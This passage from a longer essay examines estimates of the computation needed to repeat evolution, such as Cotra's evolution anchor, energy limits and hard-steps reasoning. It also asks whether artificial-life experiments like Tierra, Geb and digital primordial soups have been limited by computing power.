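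Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reached the 10⁴¹ FLOP of her evolution anchor by a similar count. (TAI is transformative AI.) She started from nematodes, tiny worms that are among the most numerous animals on Earth:

10²¹ nematodes × 10⁴ FLOP/s each = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons = 10⁴¹ FLOP

As a check, she multiplied today's 7 billion people by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and got 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, close to the figure for the worms. But there were far fewer people during most of human evolution, so she treated the average ancestor as a nematode.

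Cotra's total is close to the low end of the range from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, although the two calculations count different animals. If each nematode has about 300 neurons, Cotra's worms have some 3 × 10²³ neurons, about 30 times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom counted, and she allows about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. The totals are therefore close only if Shulman and Bostrom's calculation uses the neuron model that needs the least computation. With the simple 1,000-FLOP/s model, their neurons would take 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

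Both totals are far larger than the computation used in actual training runs. The largest run of 2026 used around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Cotra's figure is about 30 trillion times that.

### A world for the animals to live in

A simulated brain also needs something to perceive and act on. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objected that Cotra had counted the computation for the neurons but not for the world around them. A program that learns Go, for example, must track the board as well as run its network. Sempere didn't know how detailed the world would have to be. His examples ranged from the computer game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, to a whole planet. He noted that a £1.2 billion supercomputer with 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s was meant for the atmosphere alone.

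Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for one Minecraft world for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A model of the atmosphere on an older supercomputer would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both are negligible next to a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The computation needed depends mainly on how many animals can share a simulated world. If every nematode needed its own copy of Minecraft, simulating the world would take 50 million times as much computation as simulating the worm's brain, and the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. But doubling Cotra's total would provide enough computation to run a copy of Minecraft for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface, including the oceans. That seems more than enough for worms, though perhaps not for animals that use tools and deceive each other. Cotra thought that running the model would probably take more computation than running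 its environment, because programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games.

The blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that Cotra's bound may be vastly too low. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, the post's calculation allows one FLOP per second for each of the 10²⁸ atoms in each of 10 billion people, multiplies by a million for other life and the environment, and arrives at 10⁶⁰ FLOP. They think one FLOP per second per atom is far too little and the factor of a million is arbitrary.

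Shulman and Bostrom agree that no computer could simulate evolution atom by atom, but they doubt that a copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial world could reward abstract reasoning directly instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. They also considered putting the evolving programs into robots, which would remove the need to simulate an environment. But robots have to operate in real time, so repeating important parts of evolution might take millions of years.

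### Estimates from energy

Ege Erdil's *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* treats the Earth as a computer with a limited supply of energy, which avoids the need to count animals. Ahuja and Schmidt describe the calculation. The Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year from the sun and radiates it back into space. At the temperature of space, 3 degrees above absolute zero, Landauer's principle sets a minimum of 3 × 10⁻²³ joules for erasing a bit, so this energy would allow at most about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year.

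Erdil then reduced this number for four reasons:

| Reason | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is about 100 times as warm as space | 100 |
| One FLOP takes many erasures | 100 to 1,000 |
| Real systems use more energy than the minimum | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Most of the energy plays no part in evolution | 100 to 1,000 |

He settled on 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. The total would be 10⁴³ if every reduction were as large as possible within its range, and 10⁴⁶ if every one were as small as possible. Only the energy supply and the minimum energy per bit come from physics. The last three reductions are guesses, and they lower the total by eight to eleven orders of magnitude.

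Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the rate at which a human brain or body turns energy into computation. This gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly less than Cotra's total. The agreement supports her figure only modestly, because their conversion also requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does.

In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield estimated how much energy an artificial version of evolution would use. He estimated that simulating a robot with a worm-sized network takes about 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times as much as a tiny living animal uses. Scaling this up to a human brain and a longer test gave 0.1 exajoules (10¹⁷ joules) per individual. He multiplied that by a million to cover population size, generations, competing species and failed runs, which gave 100,000 exajoules, or about 200 years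 of the world's energy use at the 2010 rate.

Winfield called the factor of a million very optimistic, and it is a trillion times smaller than Moravec's number of trials. But his estimate of the energy needed per individual looks much too high. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 700 watts could perform the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime with less than 1/50,000 of the energy he assumed. On the same chips, Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP would take as much energy as the world would use in about 300 million years at the 2010 rate. Her figure therefore supports Winfield's conclusion that energy might rule out the evolutionary approach more strongly than his own figure does.

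### What engineers could leave out

The totals could also be far too high, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it. Where most animals die young, learning brings little benefit. Much of selection acts on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that no small change improves.

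An engineer could select for intelligence alone, using gradually harder tests, and could skip the evolution of cells and metabolism because computers run on electricity. The tests could also be much shorter than a life. Testing a person for an hour instead of thirty years would cut the computation by a factor of about 260,000. The factor would be smaller for most of the animals in these totals, and only about 500 for a worm that lives three weeks.

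Backpropagation could save even more computation, because it calculates the corrections for all the parameters at once, while natural selection only tests the animal as a whole. A program that looked for the same corrections by making random changes would need roughly one test per parameter. For a network with 100 billion parameters, backpropagation could cut the work by a factor of up to 100 billion. But it requires a measure of error that changes smoothly with the parameters, and survival doesn't provide one. A developer who used it would also be training a network rather than repeating evolution.

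Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for estimating the total savings in computation, which for all they knew could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They doubted that the savings would be large enough to make the evolutionary approach practical.

### Every observer finds that intelligence evolved

The argument assumes that Earth was a fairly typical planet. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a vast number, a computer that repeated Earth's history would almost certainly fail to produce it. Human existence doesn't rule this out, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved (an observation selection effect).

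Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, uses sonar to illustrate the problem. Bats and dolphins find their way by echoes, and people would still be here to wonder about this ability if no animal had evolved it. Its existence is therefore evidence that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve. Human intelligence does not provide evidence in the same simple way, because without it no people would be here to wonder how hard it was to evolve.

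Philosophers have not settled how to correct for the effect. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample from some group of observers, such as all civilisations. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they should also favour theories on which more observers like them exist.

Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference between SSA and SIA with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Under SSA, people who don't know their room number should consider heads and tails equally likely. If they then learn that they are in one of the first ten rooms, they should consider heads 100 times as likely as tails, since everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% would be after tails. Under SIA, they should start out considering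 tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. If they then learn that they are in one of the first ten rooms, they should consider heads and tails equally likely.

Suppose that intelligence evolves either on most planets with life (the easy case) or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ (the hard case). Under SSA, with civilisations as the group, the fact that humans evolved leaves the odds unchanged, because in both cases every civilisation comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, the same fact multiplies the odds in favour of the easy case by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Biological evidence that favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference to that result.

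SIA would therefore save the evolutionary argument, but many people distrust SIA because it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. It also implies that infinitely many observers like us certainly exist, if there was any prior chance that they did. Even SIA doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because if intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few civilisations would appear as late as ours or see an apparently empty galaxy.

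### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

People who reject SIA can still judge how hard intelligence is to evolve by looking at abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large brains, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and elephants compare well with apes in some tests. Human existence required intelligence to evolve only in our own line, so the selection effect can't explain why it also appeared in these other lines. Evolving a crow's intelligence from that of a wormlike ancestor is therefore probably not extraordinarily hard.

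This evidence doesn't cover the features all these animals share. Nervous systems evolved only once, and some lucky feature of the common ancestor may have made large brains possible later. The evidence also doesn't cover the step from a crow's intelligence to a human's. No other living species has reached human intelligence, but humans may have prevented that by killing off their closest rivals and occupying the niche.

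The timing of evolution is a different kind of evidence. The Earth will probably stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, so people appeared about four fifths of the way through its habitable period. Suppose human evolution required several hard steps in sequence, each normally taking longer than that whole period. On the few planets where all the steps happen in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, even if some are much harder than others.

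Hanson uses the analogy of a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. If we hear only about successes, a lock that normally takes 100 hours will seem to have taken about as long as one that normally takes ten. The time left over at the end will also be about as long as the time spent on each hard lock.

The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. So among planets that complete all the steps, the share that do so in the first four-fifths of the available time is (4/5)ⁿ. With seven steps this is 21%, which matches Hanson's figure. With hundreds of steps, finishing with a billion years to spare would be almost impossible, so luck can't have sped up evolution continuously throughout its history.

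Erdil used the same relation to estimate how much more computation it would take to repeat evolution if Earth was lucky. In a model of how often civilisations spread through space, Hanson estimated that about one planet in 10²⁰ produces such a civilisation. With n hard steps, a run has to last 10^(20/n) times as long to make success likely.

| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth | Extra computation needed |
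|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10²⁰ times |
| 3 | 51% | 5 million times |
| 7 | 21% | 700 times |
| 10 | 11% | 100 times |
| 20 | 1% | 10 times |

A small number of steps fits the timing best but leads to the largest correction. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's conclusion that the correction is probably no more than a millionfold, which would raise Cotra's figure to at most 10⁴⁷ FLOP. This estimate depends heavily on Hanson's model and assumes one very long run, since many short parallel runs would be much less useful.

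Perhaps no correction for luck is necessary. Erdil tentatively suggested that apes became human too quickly for the change to have been a hard step. If the important parts of intelligence evolved that recently, luck in evolving them doesn't matter. Shulman and Bostrom conclude only that at most one hard step has happened in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. This is safer, because animals with good brains may have had hundreds of millions of years to take that last step before one line did.

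The difficulty of building AI also depends on which steps in evolution were hard. Extreme luck in the evolution of the brain's basic design might make the task harder, but extreme luck in the evolution of cells or multicellular bodies would not, because engineers don't need to invent those. If the difficult part came before the apes, someone who already had an ape-like program would have far less left to do. Ten million people with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would perform about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP in 6 million years, or 1/50,000 of Cotra's total.

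Not everyone accepts that there were hard steps. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the idea in 1983 and argued that intelligence is probably rare. He reasoned that there is no obvious reason why evolution should take about as long as a star like the sun keeps a planet habitable. If it normally took much less time, people would have appeared earlier, so it probably takes far longer and Earth was lucky. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball 2025) describes recent research suggesting that the steps may not have been so improbable and stressing the role of the environment. For example, if complex animals had to wait for oxygen to build up in the air, that would explain their late arrival without luck.

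### What the bound means for dates

Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 19 years. But if spending kept rising at its recent rate for that long, a single training run would cost about a million times the yearly output of the world economy.

Cotra's own spending limit of 1% of the US economy, or about $300 billion, is more realistic. At $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that budget would buy about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP today. The table assumes that the budget stays the same and that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year. The last three rows reduce Cotra's total by the savings that Shulman and Bostrom considered possible.

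| Estimate | FLOP | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 2153 |
| Erdil | 10⁴⁵ | 2116 |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 2093 |
| Cotra, saving 5 orders of magnitude | 10³⁶ | 2065 |
| Cotra, saving 10 orders of magnitude | 10³¹ | 2036 |
| Cotra, saving 25 orders of magnitude | 10¹⁶ | Already |

The three latest dates are too early, because chips can't improve at this pace for that long. By Landauer's principle, 10⁴¹ operations on 8-bit numbers need at least 2,400 exajoules, more than four times the world's energy use in 2010. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost about $33 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the US economy. Developers would need far cheaper energy or computers that calculate without erasing information.

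The upper limit therefore doesn't guarantee human-level AI this century. It supports only the claim that some finite amount of computation would be enough, even without new insight, if intelligence is not extraordinarily hard to evolve and a suitable artificial world doesn't take too much computation to simulate. The limit also gives no reason to expect a long wait. The models of 2026 can do advanced mathematics after training with a tiny fraction of the computation in Cotra's total, though they learned from text written by people whose brains had already evolved.

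The evolutionary approach could succeed early only if most of evolution's work was unnecessary. Cutting the computation by 25 orders of magnitude would reduce it to 25 seconds on a single modern chip. Since nobody has evolved a human-level program, researchers have evidently not found a way to cut it that much.

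## Whether simulated evolution has been held back by computing power

Researchers who simulate evolution usually aim for much less than human intelligence. Many would be satisfied with a program that keeps producing new and more complex forms, as life on Earth has done. They call this open-ended evolution. It is a central goal of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computer programs and other artificial systems. Nothing yet built comes close to nature in this respect. If slow computers are the reason, artificial life may be where neural networks were in the 1990s.

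### Brooks's four explanations

In *The relationship between matter and life*, an essay in Nature, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2001) asked why both AI and artificial life had disappointed. Scientists could model fluids and nuclear explosions accurately, but their models of living things never worked as well as the real thing. Brooks offered four possible explanations: researchers might have a few settings wrong, their models might be too simple, their computers might be too slow, or the models might lack something nobody had yet imagined.

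As examples of wrong settings, he suggested that neural networks might work better with five layers of neurons instead of the usual three, and artificial evolution with populations of 100,000 or more instead of the usual thousand or fewer. He thought it unlikely that wrong settings were the problem, because someone would already have stumbled on better ones and rapid progress would have followed.

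He was wrong about the layers. Eleven years later AlexNet had eight, and its successors had many more. His reasoning assumed that people had enough computing power to try the better settings, but deep networks took too long to run for much experimenting. Slow computers were therefore partly why people used the wrong settings.

Brooks took computing power seriously. He pointed out that Deep Blue was essentially the same program that Kasparov had played in the late 1980s, but by 1997 it was so fast that Kasparov thought it played as if it had a plan. Still, Brooks spent most of the essay on whether an idea was missing. He wrote that a programmer who simulated falling objects without giving them mass would get the falling right and notice the mistake only when the objects collided. He suggested that vision might similarly depend on an undiscovered principle, without which computers could not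 recognise objects in general. Neural networks later learned to recognise them using methods that mostly existed when he wrote.

Researchers can now partly test whether artificial evolution, like neural networks, has been held back by computing power. Several recent experiments have used populations of more than 100,000, so researchers no longer have to guess about the effect of population size.

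### What evolved in Tierra and Avida

The ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, the best-known early system, around 1990. In Tierra, short programs share the memory and processor of a simulated computer. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions and did nothing but copy itself into free memory. Copying errors and random changes to the memory produced variants, and the system deleted programs to make room for new ones. Nobody scored the programs, and those that copied themselves most successfully became common.

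Shorter programs soon evolved, since they took less time to copy. Then parasites appeared that were less than half the length of the original program. They had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbouring program's instead. Other programs evolved that took over a parasite's processor time to copy themselves. Some could do so only when several of them were close together.

Chris Adami's group based Avida on Tierra but gave programs extra processor time for solving arithmetic or logic problems. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. The hardest task was to compare two numbers bit by bit and report where they agreed. Programs that could do this evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler tasks also earned extra time, but in none of 50 when only the hardest task did.

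Both systems eventually stopped producing novelty. Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* gives the usual explanation, that the programs exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. Standish also tested whether Tierra's programs became more complex when selection no longer favoured short ones. He gave each program processor time in proportion to its length, and estimated how many of its instructions affected its behaviour towards other programs. In a run of 6 billion instructions, the longest programs grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but most of the extra length had no effect on that behaviour. About 70 of the original program's 80 instructions mattered, compared with about 34 in a later program of 397.

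Standish warned that his run was fairly short and that complexity might take much longer to build up. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a different simulation that executed about 3 billion instructions a second. At that speed, Standish's whole run would take two seconds. Measuring the complexity in Standish's run took much more computation, nearly eight years of processor time spread over many processors. Slow computers clearly held back the study of evolved programs, whether or not they held back the evolution itself.

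Tierra also failed differently from early neural networks. Norvig's network at Berkeley was still running without a result when he and his fellow students gave up. Tierra produced its parasites quickly, then stopped producing much that was new while still running. More time alone would probably not have helped, but a larger or richer world might have. Ray later spread Tierra across the internet, hoping that a more complex environment would rapidly produce many new forms. According to Standish, Ray's team got programs made of several cooperating parts to survive mutation, but the programs did not become more complex.

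In *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Taylor (2015) argues that artificial evolutionary systems lack more than computing power. Besides variation, inheritance and selection, he writes, open-ended evolution requires individuals that are robust enough to reproduce and able to have offspring more complex than themselves. Their world must allow an almost unlimited variety of individuals and interactions. Mutations must often lead to other workable designs, and something must keep up the pressure to change.

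Tierra meets only some of these conditions. The part of the system that interprets a program's instructions can't evolve. Tierra and Avida also stop programs from overwriting each other, which made long runs possible but limits how the programs can interact. In nature, by contrast, animals have evolved new senses and new ways to act on their surroundings. A faster computer would not remove Tierra's limits. But a world rich enough to avoid them would take more computation to simulate, so Taylor's requirements don't rule out computing power as a limit.

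### Geb and the demand for scalability

In Geb, a system created by Alastair Channon, small neural networks control simulated creatures that live on a square grid. The creatures' genes determine how the networks grow. As in Tierra, there is no score, and a creature's success depends on how it interacts with others. The creatures evolved behaviours that include following, fighting, fleeing and mimicry.

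Geb was the first artificial system to pass a widely used statistical test for open-ended evolution. The test measures how long genes stay in use and compares this with how long they stay in use in a copy of the system where survival is random. To pass, a system must keep producing new genes that last longer than chance would explain, and their accumulated success must keep growing. After Geb passed, Channon looked for weaknesses in the test and found two.

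In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon later tested whether larger worlds produce more complex creatures. He measured complexity by the number of different genes involved in building a creature's network, and recorded the highest value in the population. He varied the grid's side length from 10 to 80 cells and the maximum network size from 20 to 160 neurons, with 20 runs for each combination.

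When he raised only one of these limits, complexity grew at first and then levelled off. When he raised both together, it kept growing, but only with the logarithm of their size:

maximum complexity ≈ a + b × log(s)

Here s is the factor by which both limits grow, and a and b are fitted constants. Each doubling of both limits adds the same amount of complexity but takes more compute than the last. A grid with sides twice as long holds four times as many creatures, and if each can have twice as many neurons, the world can contain eight times as many neurons in total. Training compute grew about 6-billion-fold from AlexNet to the largest runs of 2026. If the compute needed for a run is proportional to the total number of neurons, the same growth would allow about eleven doublings in Geb, compared with the three covered by Channon's experiments.

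Slow growth is not necessarily a bad sign. A language model's loss also falls slowly as computation grows, but lower loss brought abilities that people could see and use. The behaviour of creatures in Geb is harder to interpret, so nobody can say what a creature gains from one more active gene. Channon thought logarithmic growth would be enough to evolve more complex behaviour than anyone had seen in artificial life, but matching nature in a feasible time would almost certainly require faster growth. He suggested looking for systems that can go through major transitions, such as the change from single cells to bodies.

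A system can benefit from more hardware only if its design lets it grow. In *Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation*, Ackley (2016) calls a computer indefinitely scalable if its owners can keep expanding it without redesigning it, limited only by money, space or electricity. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) report that researchers now consider a related property, complexity that keeps growing as the simulated world grows, essentially necessary for open-ended evolution.

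*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites Channon's results as evidence that computing power at least partly limits artificial life. The results support this claim, since Geb's ceiling rose whenever Channon enlarged both the world and the brains, but they don't show that simulated evolution is close to producing anything like an animal. The paper also points out that single processors have almost stopped getting faster, so most new computing power comes from using many at once.

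### Larger worlds and better senses

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) simulated much larger worlds on modern graphics chips. The largest had over a million cells and more than 60,000 agents, each with its own neural network of about 22,000 parameters. The agents had no goal or reward. They needed water, energy and a material called biomass, and an agent that had collected enough could produce a copy of itself with small random changes to its network.

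One set of experiments took place on a beach. At first, agents wandered out of the water, could not find their way back, and died. Biomass from their bodies built up on land until too little remained in the water to support the population. Agents that could walk inland, eat and return would have plenty of food. When agents had a compass to sense which way they faced, populations often evolved this behaviour, which the researchers call mining.

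| World size in cells | Starting agents | Runs in which mining evolved | Runs that died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | None |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | None |
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | None |

Without a compass, mining evolved in only one of the twenty runs, in the largest world, and every population in the smaller worlds died out. Bejjani and colleagues compared worlds of 128 × 128 and 512 × 512 cells in a further 192 runs, and found that a compass helped more than the extra space. Sixteen times as much space raised the rate at which mining evolved about sixfold, while a compass raised it about 35-fold.

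Bejjani and colleagues also tested whether one large world is equivalent to many small ones. They ran 4 worlds of 512 × 512 cells, 16 of 256 × 256 and 64 of 128 × 128, so each set had the same total area and the same number of starting agents. When agents had a compass, mining evolved in all 4 of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but only unreliably in the smallest. The team concluded that large worlds have different dynamics from small ones.

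A simpler possible explanation is that large worlds succeed reliably because they provide more attempts and because a local disaster rarely kills everyone. A 512 × 512 world contains sixteen areas of 128 × 128, and a discovery in any one of them can spread to the rest. If each area had only an even chance of discovering mining, all sixteen would fail about once in 65,000 runs. The experiment doesn't show that large worlds produce abilities that small worlds can't, and mining did evolve in two of the four smallest worlds.

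Experiments in an ocean world suggest the same thing. Agents that could see their surroundings foraged better than blind ones and attacked more accurately. Larger worlds held more agents and gave more consistent results, but the sighted agents were no more skilled in them. In the 128 × 128 world, they made 0.78 kills per attack and held 41% of all the biomass, compared with 0.73 and 37% in a world with 64 times the area.

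These experiments also help answer Brooks's question about population size. On the beach, populations that started with 128 agents evolved mining as often as those that started with 8,192. Within 50,000 steps they had all reached a similar size, because the food supply determined how many agents could live there. Researchers who want a larger population therefore have to build a world that can feed it.

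The team at Harvard's Kempner Institute plans to spread its worlds over several graphics chips, according to the institute's article *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026). Aaron Walsman, who led the study, hopes larger worlds will produce something like an octopus or a bird. He doesn't know whether that would take an enormous world or a small, well-designed one.

### Programs that copy themselves

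Ray gave Tierra its first self-copying program. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether one could arise from random code. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. The system repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program and split it again, so each half could change the other. Nothing rewarded copying. Within 16,000 rounds, self-copying programs had taken over in 40% of runs. They arose about as often without random mutation, and the researchers concluded that the main cause was programs modifying themselves and each other.

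Two years later, some of the same team weakened this conclusion. In the original experiments, the researchers noticed a self-copying program only after it had spread. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) could detect the first one directly, and they compared the soup with generating programs at random.

| Source of the programs | Programs tested, on average, before one copied itself |
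|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Random, but half the bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one other useful value made more common | 94,000 |

The soup did better than completely random bytes, but choosing the bytes sensibly produced a self-copying program in about one-fiftieth as many tests as the soup needed. Compared with using completely random bytes, this helped as much as a 300-fold increase in computing power would have. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), John Koza had also found self-copying programs by random search. Self-copying programs still needed interaction to spread through the soup.

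The programming language matters even more. In a minimal language called SUBLEQ, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no self-copying programs emerge after billions of executions. The shortest one they could write by hand was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. If all 25 bytes had to be right, a random string of that length would have about a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of working. Many variants may work, so the real odds may be better, but a faster computer would plainly not solve the problem. When the researchers added a self-copying program, it quickly took over.

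The largest of these experiments also rewarded programs for doing useful calculations. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs among 32 separate areas. Each area had its own formula, such as a quadratic or cubic polynomial, and programs that calculated it correctly got more chances to interact. The programs still had to evolve their own way of copying themselves. Because the processor had no multiplication instruction, they also had to evolve loops that multiply by repeated addition.

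Self-copying and problem-solving evolved together. The first successful copying method filled the whole program, so the number of solved problems fell as it spread. A more compact method later replaced it, and code for the task filled the freed space. This replacement happened even without tasks, but tasks made it happen sooner.

Populations that worked on a single hard formula in isolation consistently failed, even when they were rewarded for partial progress. They succeeded reliably only when one pairing in twenty could involve programs from other areas, so that solutions to easier formulas could spread and be built on. Lenski and colleagues had found much the same in Avida. Making the population five times as large as Brooks suggested helped, but only with a suitable series of problems. People had chosen all 32 formulas, so the experiment could not show whether evolution would keep producing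 new problems on its own.

### Evolution as a way to optimise

Evolutionary methods have been much more successful when people give them a goal. In evolution strategies, a technique that dates from the 1960s, a program makes many copies of a network, adds different random noise to the parameters of each, and scores the results. It then moves the original parameters towards the noise that scored well:

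new θ = θ + (r / nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

θ stands for the parameters, n for the number of copies, εᵢ for the noise added to copy i, Fᵢ for its score, σ for the size of the noise and r for the size of the step. The sum estimates the gradient without backpropagation.

In 2017 Tim Salimans, Sutskever and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to teach a simulated human figure to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores. On Atari video games, the method needed three to ten times as much playing experience as a standard form of reinforcement learning to reach similar scores. But the work was easy to divide among many processors, because they had to exchange little more than the scores, so this form of evolution benefited a great deal from computing power.

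Language models can also propose the mutations. In AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model suggests changes to a program, an automatic test scores the new versions, and the best ones go back to the model for further changes. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, based on a 1969 discovery by Volker Strassen, took 49.

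None of this is evidence that open-ended evolution would benefit in the same way. The researchers chose the goal and the score, and the search ends once the score stops improving. Packard and colleagues distinguish optimisation from expansion. Optimisation looks for the best option within a fixed range of possibilities, while expansion adds to the range, as the first land animals did. Evolution strategies adjust a fixed list of parameters. AlphaEvolve can write almost any program, but it keeps only those that do better on the test it was given. Its mutations are also far from blind, because they come from a model trained by backpropagation on human writing.

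### How well the comparison with neural networks holds

Researchers could measure a neural network's error. LeCun's group could count misread digits, and others could check whether a larger network misread fewer. Open-ended evolution has no accepted measure of this kind. In *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) list several competing definitions and find no agreement on how to measure it. Some definitions require that new adaptations keep appearing, others that complexity can grow without limit. Novelty alone is too easy to produce. Packard and colleagues describe a very simple system by Arend Hintze that generates new entities forever, though they are all statistically much the same.

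Better measures may be possible. Standish argued that researchers needed a program that could recognise complexity, since people can't watch every long run. In 2024 a team from MIT, Sakana AI and other institutions used AI models trained on pictures and captions to search for simulations that keep producing new kinds of images. Brooks's contemporaries did not have such models, which took a great deal of computation to train. But an image that scores as new may not show anything important about the organisms in it.

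Simulated evolution also lacks backpropagation. Natural evolution managed without it, but had vastly more computation, about 10⁴¹ FLOP by Cotra's estimate. Simulated animals could instead learn by backpropagation during their lives, so that evolution had to supply only the starting network. Someone would then have to choose what the animals learn, or the animals would have to evolve a way to choose it themselves.

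Channon's logarithmic curve is the closest thing simulated evolution has to a scaling law. It covers only an eightfold range in each limit, and it predicts the number of active genes, not what the creatures can do. The lack of a better law is only weak evidence against the idea that computing power held the field back, because neural networks had no scaling law in the 1990s either. But neural networks were already commercially useful. Banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques long before anyone could predict how much better a larger network would perform. Artificial life has produced parasites and miners, which are interesting to study but gave nobody a commercial reason to pay for larger runs.

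Nobody has tried open-ended evolution with anything like the computation that neural networks receive. In Bejjani and colleagues' largest ocean runs, about 63,000 agents with 22,500 parameters each lived through 1.7 million steps. At two FLOP per parameter per step, the agents' networks used about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, around a hundredth of AlexNet's training compute. Simulating the world took more computation, but a whole run still took only about half a day on one graphics chip. Such small runs have not produced anything like an octopus, but that is weak evidence about what a run with 10²⁷ FLOP would do.

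The obvious experiment is to keep a system's rules fixed, choose a measure in advance, and increase only the system's size, over perhaps six orders of magnitude. If computing power is the limit, the measure should level off later and at a higher value in each larger run, and larger runs should produce abilities that never appear in any of a set of smaller runs with the same total computation. A success in any one of the small runs has to count, or the large run will again have an advantage just from having more attempts. If the measure levels off at about the same value in runs of every size, the rules are the limit.

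Ordinary computers could handle part of this. A thousand of them, each executing 3 billion instructions a second, could run about 8 × 10¹⁸ instructions in a month, more than a billion times as many as Standish's run of Tierra. They would have to simulate one connected world together, which is why Ackley's standard matters. The researchers would also need a faster way to measure complexity than Standish's method, which took eight years of processor time. Standish had already tried a rougher count that took three hours and gave similar results.

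Testing only one set of rules might still give a misleading answer, because good rules for evolution might show no advantage in a small world, like the Transformer on a 1990 computer. Researchers would therefore have to compare several sets of rules at several sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the Transformer and the LSTM.
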